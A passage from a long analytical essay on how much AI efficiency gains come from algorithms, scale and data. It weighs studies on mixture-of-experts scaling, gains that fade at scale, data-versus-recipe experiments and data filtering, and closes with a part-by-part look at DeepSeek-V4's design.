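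The reconstruction also combines two inconsistent measurements. The Transformer's 352x comes from curves with exponents near 0.09, while the 3.7x for the Chinchilla correction comes from Hoffmann's formula, which implies an exponent of 0.154. Different text and tokenizers can produce this difference, and Gundlach and colleagues' value for the modern Transformer agrees well with a later study that used the same tokenizer. Still, one set of Transformers can't follow both curves, so the product is a rough estimate even if each factor is right in its own setting.

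The 352x figure also conflicts with the 2024 statistical study's estimate for the Transformer itself, which was 9.6x. It is about ten times the top of that estimate's interval, 34.5x. The earlier estimate comes from real models of widely varying quality, and the later one from controlled comparisons at far smaller budgets, so neither settles the question. A direct test would need LSTMs trained with at least a thousand times more compute than those comparisons used.

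The reconstruction's 3,360x falls short of 22,000x by a factor of about 6.5. The team left out two estimates as too uncertain, up to 3x for data and 1.68x for tokenizers. Including both would add a factor of up to about 5 and close most of the gap. Agreement with 22,000x would still be weak confirmation, because that figure is an extrapolation with a very wide interval.

In early 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He objects that advances that grow more valuable with scale can't explain this, because scale hardly changed. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

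### Mixture-of-experts models

The reconstruction may also understate how much depends on scale. Its largest constant gain is the 2x for mixture-of-experts models. These models replace one of the large blocks in a Transformer layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model store a lot while doing little computation per token. DeepSeek's larger V4 model, for example, uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.

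Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced this old idea to language modeling in 2017, using LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues based their 2x estimate on earlier comparisons and trained no such models themselves. Several of those comparisons found gains of about 2x or less. Forethought argues that 2x is too low and that the gain grows with compute, citing two studies of scaling laws.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). They estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. This factor exceeds 40 above 10^25 FLOP, according to their fitted formula.

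Two years earlier, Aidan Clark and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Clark's team training every model on 130 billion tokens of text, which left the larger ones with too little training. This hurt mixture-of-experts models more because they need more training to do well. When the amount of text grows with the model, their advantage over dense models widens. Whether this advance appeared to gain or lose value with scale therefore depended on how researchers split compute between model size and text, the same choice on which Chinchilla and Kaplan differ.

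For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the gain depends mainly on the share of experts that are active and on the compute budget. With 3.1 percent of experts active, their formula gives a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and its coefficients imply that the gain rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute.

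They also tested the prediction with a larger experiment, which no one has done for the LSTM. They trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute but reached a lower training loss and did slightly better on a set of tests. Both runs used much more compute than the experiments behind the formula. The result supports the predicted size of the gain, but a single comparison can't show how fast the gain grows with scale.

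Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree on its size. At 10^20 FLOP, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of between 4x and 5x, against 20x from Krajewski and colleagues. The growth is slow in both, with the gain taking about a thousandfold increase in compute to double in one and a hundred-thousandfold increase in the other. It may also depend on the model's design. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. Counting FLOP also somewhat overstates the advantage of these models, since all of the experts take up memory even when most are idle.

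Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360x to about 11,800x. Using 20x would raise it to 33,600x, more than the 22,000x it was meant to explain. Those substitutions would be wrong for 2023, though, because the designs with many small experts that produced the larger gains came later. They are more relevant to a 2026 model, in which an idea from 2017 may contribute several times as much as it did in its early forms.

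### What is left for newer ideas

Byrnes multiplies a few rough factors to get his estimate of less than 10x since 2018, which excludes the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He starts with 2x for mixture-of-experts models and raises it to 3x to allow for refinements in DeepSeek-V3. From the paper's ablations he takes less than 1.5x for the smaller changes to the Transformer and its tokenizer. He then guesses another 2x for techniques the paper didn't cover. Together these make 9x.

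Byrnes put the figure at 3x to 5x in an earlier version of his post, but raised it after readers objected. One of them listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including new ways to balance the load among experts, compress the model's working memory and predict several tokens at once. Byrnes counts methods that make it practical to process long texts separately, because he thinks they are important but doesn't know how to express them as a reduction in compute.

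His estimate is sensitive to the mixture-of-experts figure. If the gain at large budgets is 7x instead of 3x, the same calculation gives 21x, or about 46 percent a year over eight years instead of 32 percent. Most of that increase would come from running an old idea at larger scale with better-designed experts.

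## The view that many advances fail to carry over to larger models

Byrnes takes the value of several newer techniques from ablations in a 3.6-million-parameter model and assumes that they are worth about as much in a frontier model. Many people who train large models wouldn't assume that, because in their experience an idea that improves a small model may help a larger one less, have no effect, or make it worse. On this view, developers have to find and test new advances each time they scale up, and some older advances helped only models that nobody uses any more.

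### Trying an idea at several sizes

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this work in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that ideas are plentiful and the hard part is choosing which to pursue. A team tries an idea in a small model, then at several larger sizes, and spends much of its time working out why the idea failed or succeeded. It plots the results, draws a trend line and judges whether the trend will hold for the full-sized model. OpenAI published such a plot for GPT-4, with a curve through the smaller runs that predicted the final model's performance.

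Douglas called this evidence imperfect because a team can't know whether the trend will hold. He said it has held very well for certain architectures, but "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". He agreed when Patel suggested that for every smooth curve that gets published, many other runs went flat. Readers of technical reports therefore mostly see the techniques that worked and can't count those that failed.

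This is also why developers keep paying for large research runs when small ones are much cheaper. A team that works only with small models can keep making them more efficient and end up with methods that don't scale. Douglas said that developers have to keep investing in runs at the frontier to find out whether their methods scale.

His account carries weight because he was describing his own job. But he named no technique that failed and gave no failure rate, so his account is consistent with a failure rate of 10% or 90%.

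### How slowly a gain can fade

A gain can fade too slowly for small experiments to detect and still be gone at frontier scale. Suppose that a technique saves a factor f₀ of compute at a test budget C₀, and that the saving shrinks as a power of compute:

f(C) = f₀·(C/C₀)^(−β)

The technique breaks even when f(C) = 1, which happens at

C = C₀·f₀^(1/β)

In a hypothetical case, a technique saves 1.2x at 10^19 FLOP and β is 0.02. At 10^20 FLOP it saves 1.15x, a change too small to distinguish from noise in most experiments. It breaks even near 10^23 FLOP, about 9,000 times the test budget. At 10^26 FLOP, using it takes 15 percent more compute than leaving it out. With the same β, a technique that starts with a twofold gain breaks even only at 10^15 times the test budget, far beyond any real training run.

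So small multipliers, which Amodei says companies find all the time, are the most likely to disappear as models get larger. An advance as large as the Transformer could lose some of its value with scale and still be well worth using, though evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the Transformer becomes more valuable with scale.

An idea can also seem to help less in a larger model even though its true benefit hasn't changed. If a team tests a hundred ideas and keeps the ten with the best results, some of those ten will have done well partly by luck. As a group, the ten will tend to do worse in the next round of tests, whatever the size of the model.

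### Does old progress become irrelevant?

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post by Greenblatt and Lifland, imagines AI companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of staff and working time, to judge how much automated researchers would speed up progress. In a 2025 online discussion of the post, one commenter objected that researchers had published plenty of ideas that looked promising at small scale but gave no gain, or did harm, when developers combined them with existing methods at larger scale. The commenter guessed that developers typically show that a new training algorithm works using an amount of compute within a factor of 100 of the final run, but admitted having no inside knowledge.

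The reply was that a strong form of this view makes all algorithmic progress to date irrelevant to powerful AI, if such AI takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as today's frontier models. That can't be wholly true, because people still use Transformers, mixture-of-experts models and batch normalization, a relative of layer normalization. (The last example is a poor one for language models, where layer normalization and its descendants took over.)

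The first side accepted that existing gains accumulate, but replied that adding to them takes more and more resources. The economist Charles Jones allowed for a similar effect in a 1995 growth model: "fishing out", in which each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

This answer drops the claim that old advances stop working but keeps the claim that new ones are expensive to confirm. The Transformer's history supports dropping the first claim. The larger of the two original Transformers took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model took roughly 10^25, so the architecture has remained useful through a 400,000-fold increase in compute. But because the Transformer is a technique that lasted, its history can't show how many less famous ones were abandoned.

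Another argument in the same discussion was that experiments on small models can't reveal some advances at all. One participant thought that researchers probably couldn't have developed reasoning models, or models that use software tools, through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2. Models that small aren't capable enough to learn these skills, so the experiments would have produced no signal. If that is right, each new scale may require its own advances, even if the old ones all still work.

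### Sorting advances by the compute they need

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago tried to sort well-known techniques by how much they depend on scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains over its predecessor at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives little benefit or does harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. Neither class includes techniques that help small models but fail in large ones, the kind that Douglas warned about.

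The team estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain from published results, measuring compute as active parameters multiplied by training steps. It then trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A dash in the table means the team reported no estimate or experiment for that technique or combination.

| Technique | Class | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
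|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20x to 50x | — | — |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7x to 11x | — | — |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8x to 7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Rotary position signals | Independent | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |
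| The three independent techniques together | Independent | — | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Three of these techniques change how a Transformer processes earlier text. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, which reduces computation on long passages. Multi-query attention shares stored information among the parallel parts of the attention mechanism, so the model needs less memory when it generates text. FlashAttention does the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data inside the chip. This saves time but not FLOP, so its estimated gain is 1x. In the experiment, it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

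The team classified each technique largely by its history. Layer normalization sped up the small networks of 2016, and large models still use it or something similar, so the team called it compute-independent. They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent because attention has a high overhead and an earlier study had found LSTMs more efficient at small scale. For mixture-of-experts models, they argued that the greatest benefits come in runs above 10^23 FLOP, where developers can spread many experts over a lot of hardware. The top of the range for mixture-of-experts, 11x, is the ratio of chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in many other ways.

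### What the small GPT-2 models showed

The team trained every model for 50,000 steps on a public collection of web text, compared with about 600,000 steps for a full run of the GPT-2 replication they started from. They then counted how many steps each modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. A model that needed half as many steps as the baseline had a gain of 2x. If a model never reached that loss, the team measured how quickly the baseline had reached the modified model's best loss.

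Sanderson and colleagues interpret the results as supporting their division of techniques into two classes. The independent techniques helped at both model sizes, while the dependent ones hurt the smaller model and had almost no net effect on the larger one.

The same results also show what looks like fading, as the combined gain from the three independent techniques fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop came from each technique helping less in the larger model, not from greater overlap between them. Multiplying their separate gains gives 3.65x in the smaller model and 1.92x in the larger one, so the combined gain was about 95 percent of the product in both.

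This is weak evidence that layer normalization or rotary position signals will be worthless at the frontier. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one had more useful training left, and the gain from a technique can change during training. Two model sizes are also too few to distinguish a steady decline from a single odd result. The paper's abstract gives the combined gain as "up to" 3.5x, which is accurate but comes from the smaller model alone.

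FlashAttention gives a rough idea of the noise. It does the same calculation as ordinary attention, so it should leave learning almost unchanged, yet it scored 1.06x in the smaller model. An idea with no true gain could easily have scored the same and then appeared to fail to carry over to the larger model.

Some of the figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both better than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a model that beats the baseline's final loss must have a gain of at least 1x, but the reported gains are 0.96x and 0.93x. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from clearly hurting performance to clearly improving it as the model grew. That would support the compute-dependent class better than the reported gains do.

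### Finding an advance and getting its full value

Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, drew a bolder conclusion from the work. He wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain. That share depends on how the gains are counted. If the gains estimated from earlier papers multiply, compute-dependent advances account for 86 to 89 percent of the logarithm of the total, close to the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

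Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and the main author of the post about slow corporations, disputed the claim about development in a reply to Josephson. He pointed out that researchers had found all three of the largest advances under discussion (the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention) in small experiments. The final runs in the original papers used around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the frontier runs of 2025. He thought the first successful tests had probably used 5 to 100 times less than that.

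Greenblatt separated two questions that Josephson had combined. The first is whether an advance is as useful in a small model as in a large one, and the second is whether researchers can find it with small experiments. An advance could save 1.2x in a small model and 20x in a large one, and researchers could still find it that way if the gain grew along a predictable curve. In principle, they could even predict a large gain from small experiments in which the technique made models worse, provided the harm shrank steadily as models grew.

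The evidence in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* supports him on the Transformer. Its estimate of 20x to 50x comes from the original translation experiments, in which the two Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. So a gain that large already appeared in runs that are very small by today's standards, though it may have grown since. Gundlach and colleagues' tiny Transformers were also well ahead of LSTMs.

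Multi-query attention is an even weaker example of an advance that needs scale. Its purpose is to make text generation more efficient, which the Chicago team didn't test. The researcher who introduced it in 2019 had already reported a twelvefold speedup in translation models, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. Greenblatt suspects that few people cared about generation efficiency at the time. Engineers can also use simple arithmetic to calculate how much memory it saves in a large model, without training one.

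He acknowledged that his examples are limited. Large single advances are probably easier to spot, so researchers would tend to find them early and in small models. The many minor refinements in current systems may be much less predictable, and outsiders can't see most of them. Even for the famous advances, companies probably used more compute to develop their current versions.

Neither of them raised the Chinchilla correction, which is a counterexample because it gave almost no benefit at the scale of Greenblatt's examples. Hoffmann and colleagues needed much larger runs to establish it, but their largest experiments were still smaller than Chinchilla, and they predicted the result before training that model.

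Josephson's position is closer to Greenblatt's than the headline claim suggests. He accepts that leading companies don't need constant frontier-scale runs, because experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips probably give them enough signal. But he argues that experiments now called "small" use far more compute than they once did. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips running for a week at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, some 2,000 times as much as the runs Greenblatt cited. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were uncertain to what extent many small experiments could replace large ones.

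Other readers discussed OpenAI's record of predicting model performance. One noted that the company had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Another asked whether its researchers had foreseen GPT-4.5's disappointing results. A third had heard rumors that GPT-4.5 reached a good pretraining loss but did badly on actual tasks. If so, the scaling law may have correctly predicted loss, which was a poor guide to performance on those tasks. An algorithmic advance could likewise keep its full effect on loss in larger models but improve their useful abilities less.

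One reader argued that if most advances help more at larger scales, the field has kept up its pace partly by moving to larger scales, so progress should slow much more sharply once compute stops growing and the budget is fixed. Forethought estimates that efficiency at a constant 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months, very roughly half the speed measured without that restriction. Almost all of that gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Small models have therefore gained rather little from the later advances, the reverse of the failure that Douglas described.

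### Telling a fading gain from a badly tuned baseline

A technique can look strong in a small model because the researchers tuned it carefully and ran the older method with default settings. When a developer later tests it in a large model against a well-tuned version of the older method, the gain shrinks or vanishes, and the technique appears to have failed at scale. A developer may also reject a technique that would have worked, because they copied its small-model settings into a large model where those settings no longer suit it.

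Both mistakes are especially easy to make with optimizers, because the best learning rate for one can be quite wrong for another. For example, SGD's old reputation for being much worse than Adam seems to have come more from poor settings than from scale. The same doubt applies when researchers compare AdamW with any newer optimizer, such as Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024.

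Researchers could separate the explanations by varying tuning and scale independently. They could train models with a new optimizer and with AdamW at four compute budgets, say 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, trying 20 combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings for each optimizer at each budget. Every run would have to finish its own learning-rate schedule, because the loss often drops late in training and a comparison partway through can favor the wrong method. Repeating the best runs with different random starting points would show how much of any difference was noise.

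At each budget, the researchers would compare the new optimizer with AdamW twice, once using AdamW's usual settings and once using its best ones. If the advantage disappears in the second comparison even for the smallest model, the original gain came from a badly tuned baseline. If the advantage survives tuning but shrinks as the budget grows, the gain is real but fades with scale. The researchers would also run the new optimizer at the largest budget with the settings that worked best for the small model. If it does badly with those settings but well after retuning, only the settings failed to carry over.

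The last step would be to extrapolate the fitted gain to 10^22 FLOP, publish the prediction and then train both versions at that budget. Excluding the repeated runs, the experiment would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek's larger V4 model. The Chicago team could not come close to affording this, but a company that trains frontier models easily could.

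## The view that better data explains most of the gains

Developers have changed their training text as well as their optimizers over the years, and estimates based on publication dates count both changes as algorithmic progress. A fair test of two optimizers would train both on the same text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He thinks data accounts for a large share of what they usually call algorithmic progress. If he is right, time trends overstate how much older architectures and optimizers contributed, because some of the gains came from work on datasets.

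Millidge's main example compares two model families, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. He suspects that Llama 2 would do better on things nobody measures, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008.

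Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. At equal model size, Qwen3 therefore also had about 18 times as much training compute. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes". He makes exceptions, chiefly for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and he thought in 2025 that true algorithmic progress was picking up again.

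*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains how data can stand in for compute. A model learns common patterns first and rare ones later. Advanced math is rare on the web, so a model trained on raw web pages picks up forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it can do much math. If one page in 10,000 contains a certain kind of proof, the model must read a million pages to see 100 of them. If a developer raises the share to one page in 100, the model needs only 10,000 pages. On a math test this looks like a large gain in training efficiency, even though the architecture is the same.

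The argument therefore applies more to some estimates than to others. The 2024 statistical study measured loss on texts such as Wikipedia articles, and synthetic exam questions do little to lower that loss. Anson Ho's newer estimate of 10x a year is about capability, which such questions can raise a great deal. Ho says in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer for this reason.

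The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view by looking at how quickly companies catch up. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that data must be driving most of the progress, since a rival can collect training data by querying a public model but can't extract training tricks that way. This is weak evidence, because rivals can learn many tricks from what DeepSeek and others publish.

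### Old recipes on new data

Millidge had suggested a better test, training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data with compute fixed. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) reported a larger experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and compared the results.

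The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differ in optimizer, position signals, normalization, activation and initialization. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

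Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They ruled out comparing loss on a fixed text because the models were trained on different texts. Test scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points to narrow the uncertainty.

| What changes | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.51x | 12.0x |
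| Recipe only | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| The two gains multiplied | 1.87x | 44x |
| Data and recipe together, as estimated | 1.57x | 15x |

At 10^19 FLOP, the separate gain from data is 3.24 times the gain from the recipe. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the product of the two gains. The recipe gain of 24 percent a year is close to Byrnes's rough estimate, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, of about 30 percent a year since 2018.

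Neither figure includes the gain from the Transformer, because every model in the experiment, including GPT-2, already is one. The Transformer is the advance that contributes most in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The experiment also doesn't measure the gain from mixture of experts, which OLMo-2 doesn't use. It therefore compares data with the modest refinements of 2019 to 2025, and the oldest and largest advances could still be worth far more than 12x.

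### Why the two gains do not multiply

The joint estimate for better data and recipes is only 15x, though multiplying the separate estimates of 12.0x for data and 3.7x for recipes might be expected to give 44x. The gap is puzzling because Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. In a grid of models trained with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection of data explained 88 percent of the variance in scores.

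Scores that add do not guarantee compute gains that multiply. Suppose that new data raises the score by d points and a new recipe raises it by r points, and that together they raise it by exactly d + r. To turn points into compute, one has to find how much more compute the old recipe would need on the old data. If S(C) is the old combination's score with compute C, the joint gain f satisfies

S(f·C) = S(C) + d + r

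The gain f equals the product of the separate gains if S rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but generally not if the relationship is curved.

Suppose the old combination of data and recipe scores 40 percent with some compute budget, 42 percent with 4 times as much and 44 percent with 8 times as much. The new data and the new recipe each add 2 points on their own, which is a 4x gain. Together they add 4 points, which is an 8x gain rather than the 16x that multiplying the separate gains would give. The scores add, but the curve gets steeper, so the first two points require 4 times the compute and the next two require only a further doubling. Multiple-choice tests can produce this shape, since very small models score near chance and improve slowly at first. If the curve flattened instead, the joint gain would be more than 16x.

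A bend in the curve probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 44x and 15x. The 2025 recipe alone gives a gain of 3.7x, but adding it to the 2025 data raises the gain from 12x to 15x, a factor of only 1.25. For the same number of points to correspond to so much less compute, the old combination's curve would have to become about six times as steep within a fifteenfold range of compute.

Noise and true overlap probably explain some of the rest. The additive model leaves 12 percent of the variance unexplained, so a typical score still differs from the model's prediction by about a third of the standard deviation of all the scores (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). Each combination in the grid had only one run, and Patel and Han extrapolated some of the compute multipliers.

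The overlap affects the total much more than the ranking. Using Shapley values, as the 2024 statistical study also did, data accounts for 72 percent of the logarithm of the 15x gain and recipes for 28 percent. But the total is small next to other estimates. The 2024 statistical study implies a gain of 2.8x a year, which would compound to about 480x over six years.

### What small models leave out

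The largest compute budget in the experiment was 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more text than that, so the experiment captured little or no benefit from the larger size of newer datasets. A developer would have to repeat OpenWebText about 3,700 times to train on as many tokens as V4's 33 trillion. In this respect, the experiment understates what data has contributed at the frontier.

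Tuning mainly affects the estimated gain from later recipes. Poor settings for the GPT-2 recipe would exaggerate that gain, while poor settings for OLMo-2 would understate it.

A public contest suggests that recipes can improve much faster than 3.7x in six years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on standardized hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. The contest measures time, not FLOP, so it also rewards code that uses the chips better, and entrants tune everything for one small model. Still, they use some ideas, such as the Muon optimizer, that came too late for OLMo-2 or that its developers didn't use.

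The choice of OLMES may also favor data. UltraFineWeb's classifier selects pages that are meant to improve a model's measured performance, and OLMES is one such measure, whereas researchers often choose architectures and optimizers by their loss. This difference may matter, because Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering text with a quality classifier can improve test scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

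One reader objected that Patel and Han should have used perplexity, a measure of prediction error whose logarithm is the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a general case for perplexity two months later in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tracks the loss of its pretrained models on text it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's latest models are below 0.8.

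Most of the recent decline came after the period that Patel and Han studied. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

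These figures can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI changed its data, recipes and compute together. The test text also comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more code would lower the loss even if the recipe stayed the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. Apparently nobody had repeated Patel and Han's experiment at a larger scale by late November 2026.

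### Filtering with more compute

Patel and Han warn that the data gains they measured might matter less in larger models. Poor text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model may have enough capacity for both.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this directly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of those samples. In the main comparison, the raw sample had 670 million tokens. The loosest of five filters kept about half of it, and the strictest, a standard research pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 percent.

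With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results, but with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the text, it gave lower loss than all five filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters, except with the largest amount of shuffled text. The shuffled documents still contained information about which words tend to occur together.

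This is partly because filtering leaves less text. A developer with a lot of compute must repeat a small, clean collection many times and gains less from each repetition, while the raw collection still contains text the model hasn't seen. Quality still matters, but with that much compute the benefit of filtering no longer makes up for the lost text.

Mohri and colleagues measured how much compute it takes for training on raw web text to give better results than training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13 percent of the text. They used samples ranging from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters reached this crossover after one pass over the smallest sample and about ten passes over the largest. Bigger models needed fewer passes. Two different methods of extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl both put the crossover near 10^30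 FLOP.

That is about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite and ten times what one forecast expects for 2030. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text. The experiments left out synthetic data and mixture-of-experts models. For now, filtering still helps when compute is the limit. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, reports significantly better scores on eight tests for models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens than for models trained on a random selection.

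Very strict filters may lose their value much sooner. DCLM-Baseline leaves 3.8 trillion tokens when applied to all of Common Crawl, and a run the size of V4's would have to repeat them almost nine times. Earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes. So a filter that looks excellent at 10^19 FLOP can be too strict for a frontier model. In that case, some of the 12.0x data gain would not carry over to the larger scale, as practitioners say happens with many model techniques.

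Millidge argues that as models grow, getting better at predicting ordinary web text helps less and less with skills such as solving new math problems. If so, adding rare material, such as expert-written and synthetic examples of those skills, could become more valuable with scale even as strict filters become less valuable. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data.

### Advances that make large runs possible

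Patel and Han also caution against concluding that model research was unimportant. They think its main contribution was probably making large amounts of compute usable at all, which small models can't show. They point to Millidge's essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which describes the history of architectures as the removal of one bottleneck after another.

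The residual connection is the simplest case. Without it, a deep network multiplies its signal at every layer. Over 100 layers, multiplying by 1.1 each time makes the signal grow about 14,000-fold, and multiplying by 0.9 shrinks it to less than 1/37,000 of its original size. Training fails in both cases, though the same multiplications would hardly matter in a network with three layers. A residual connection adds each layer's output to its input, which keeps the signal usable through many more layers.

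QK-norm, a newer technique, shows how badly a small test can mislead. Attention in a Transformer scores each earlier token by comparing its vector (the key) with the current token's vector (the query). These vectors can grow during training until the scores become so extreme that the chip's low-precision arithmetic breaks down and the loss suddenly jumps. QK-norm rescales the vectors to prevent this. Millidge says it has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones. An ablation at 10^19 FLOP would therefore measure a gain near 1x.

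Other advances relieve memory limits. Millidge says grouped-query attention (a relative of multi-query attention) and similar designs helped developers extend contexts from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Counting training FLOP captures almost none of this benefit.

The compute-equivalent gain is poorly suited to such advances because it only works if the old method could reach the same result with enough extra compute. If training with the old method breaks down above some size, extra compute can't produce that result, and the gain has no finite value. However, Millidge suspects that most bottlenecks start as slight inefficiencies that compound with scale. If so, experiments at several sizes could detect them early, because the new method would show a small gain that grows with size.

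GPT-3 limits how well this argument applies to refinements made since 2019. OpenAI gave it almost the same architecture as GPT-2, apart from sparse attention in alternate layers, and trained it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 30,000 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. Later refinements may have made runs of that size cheaper or more reliable, but they could have been essential only for even larger runs or for things GPT-3 couldn't do, such as reading more than about 2,000 tokens at once.

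## Which older techniques current models still use

Models with public recipes can be checked part by part for older techniques. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, is a good example because DeepSeek has released its weights and described its design in detail. The model splits text into tokens, represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers, passes the vectors through 61 layers and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own.

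### From text to tokens

DeepSeek-V4 has the same tokenizer as its 2024 predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, apart from a few special tokens, and the vocabulary is still about 128,000 tokens. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists byte-pair encoding among the techniques in V3. Rico Sennrich and colleagues brought this method to machine translation in 2015. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighboring pair into a new token. If "t" and "h" often occur together, they become "th", and "th" and "e" may later become "the". Byte-pair encoding can build a rare word from smaller pieces, while many earlier translation models couldn't represent words outside a fixed list.

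### The path between layers

V4 carries four versions of each token's vector, called streams, from layer to layer. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the update as

X′ = B·X + C·F(A·X)

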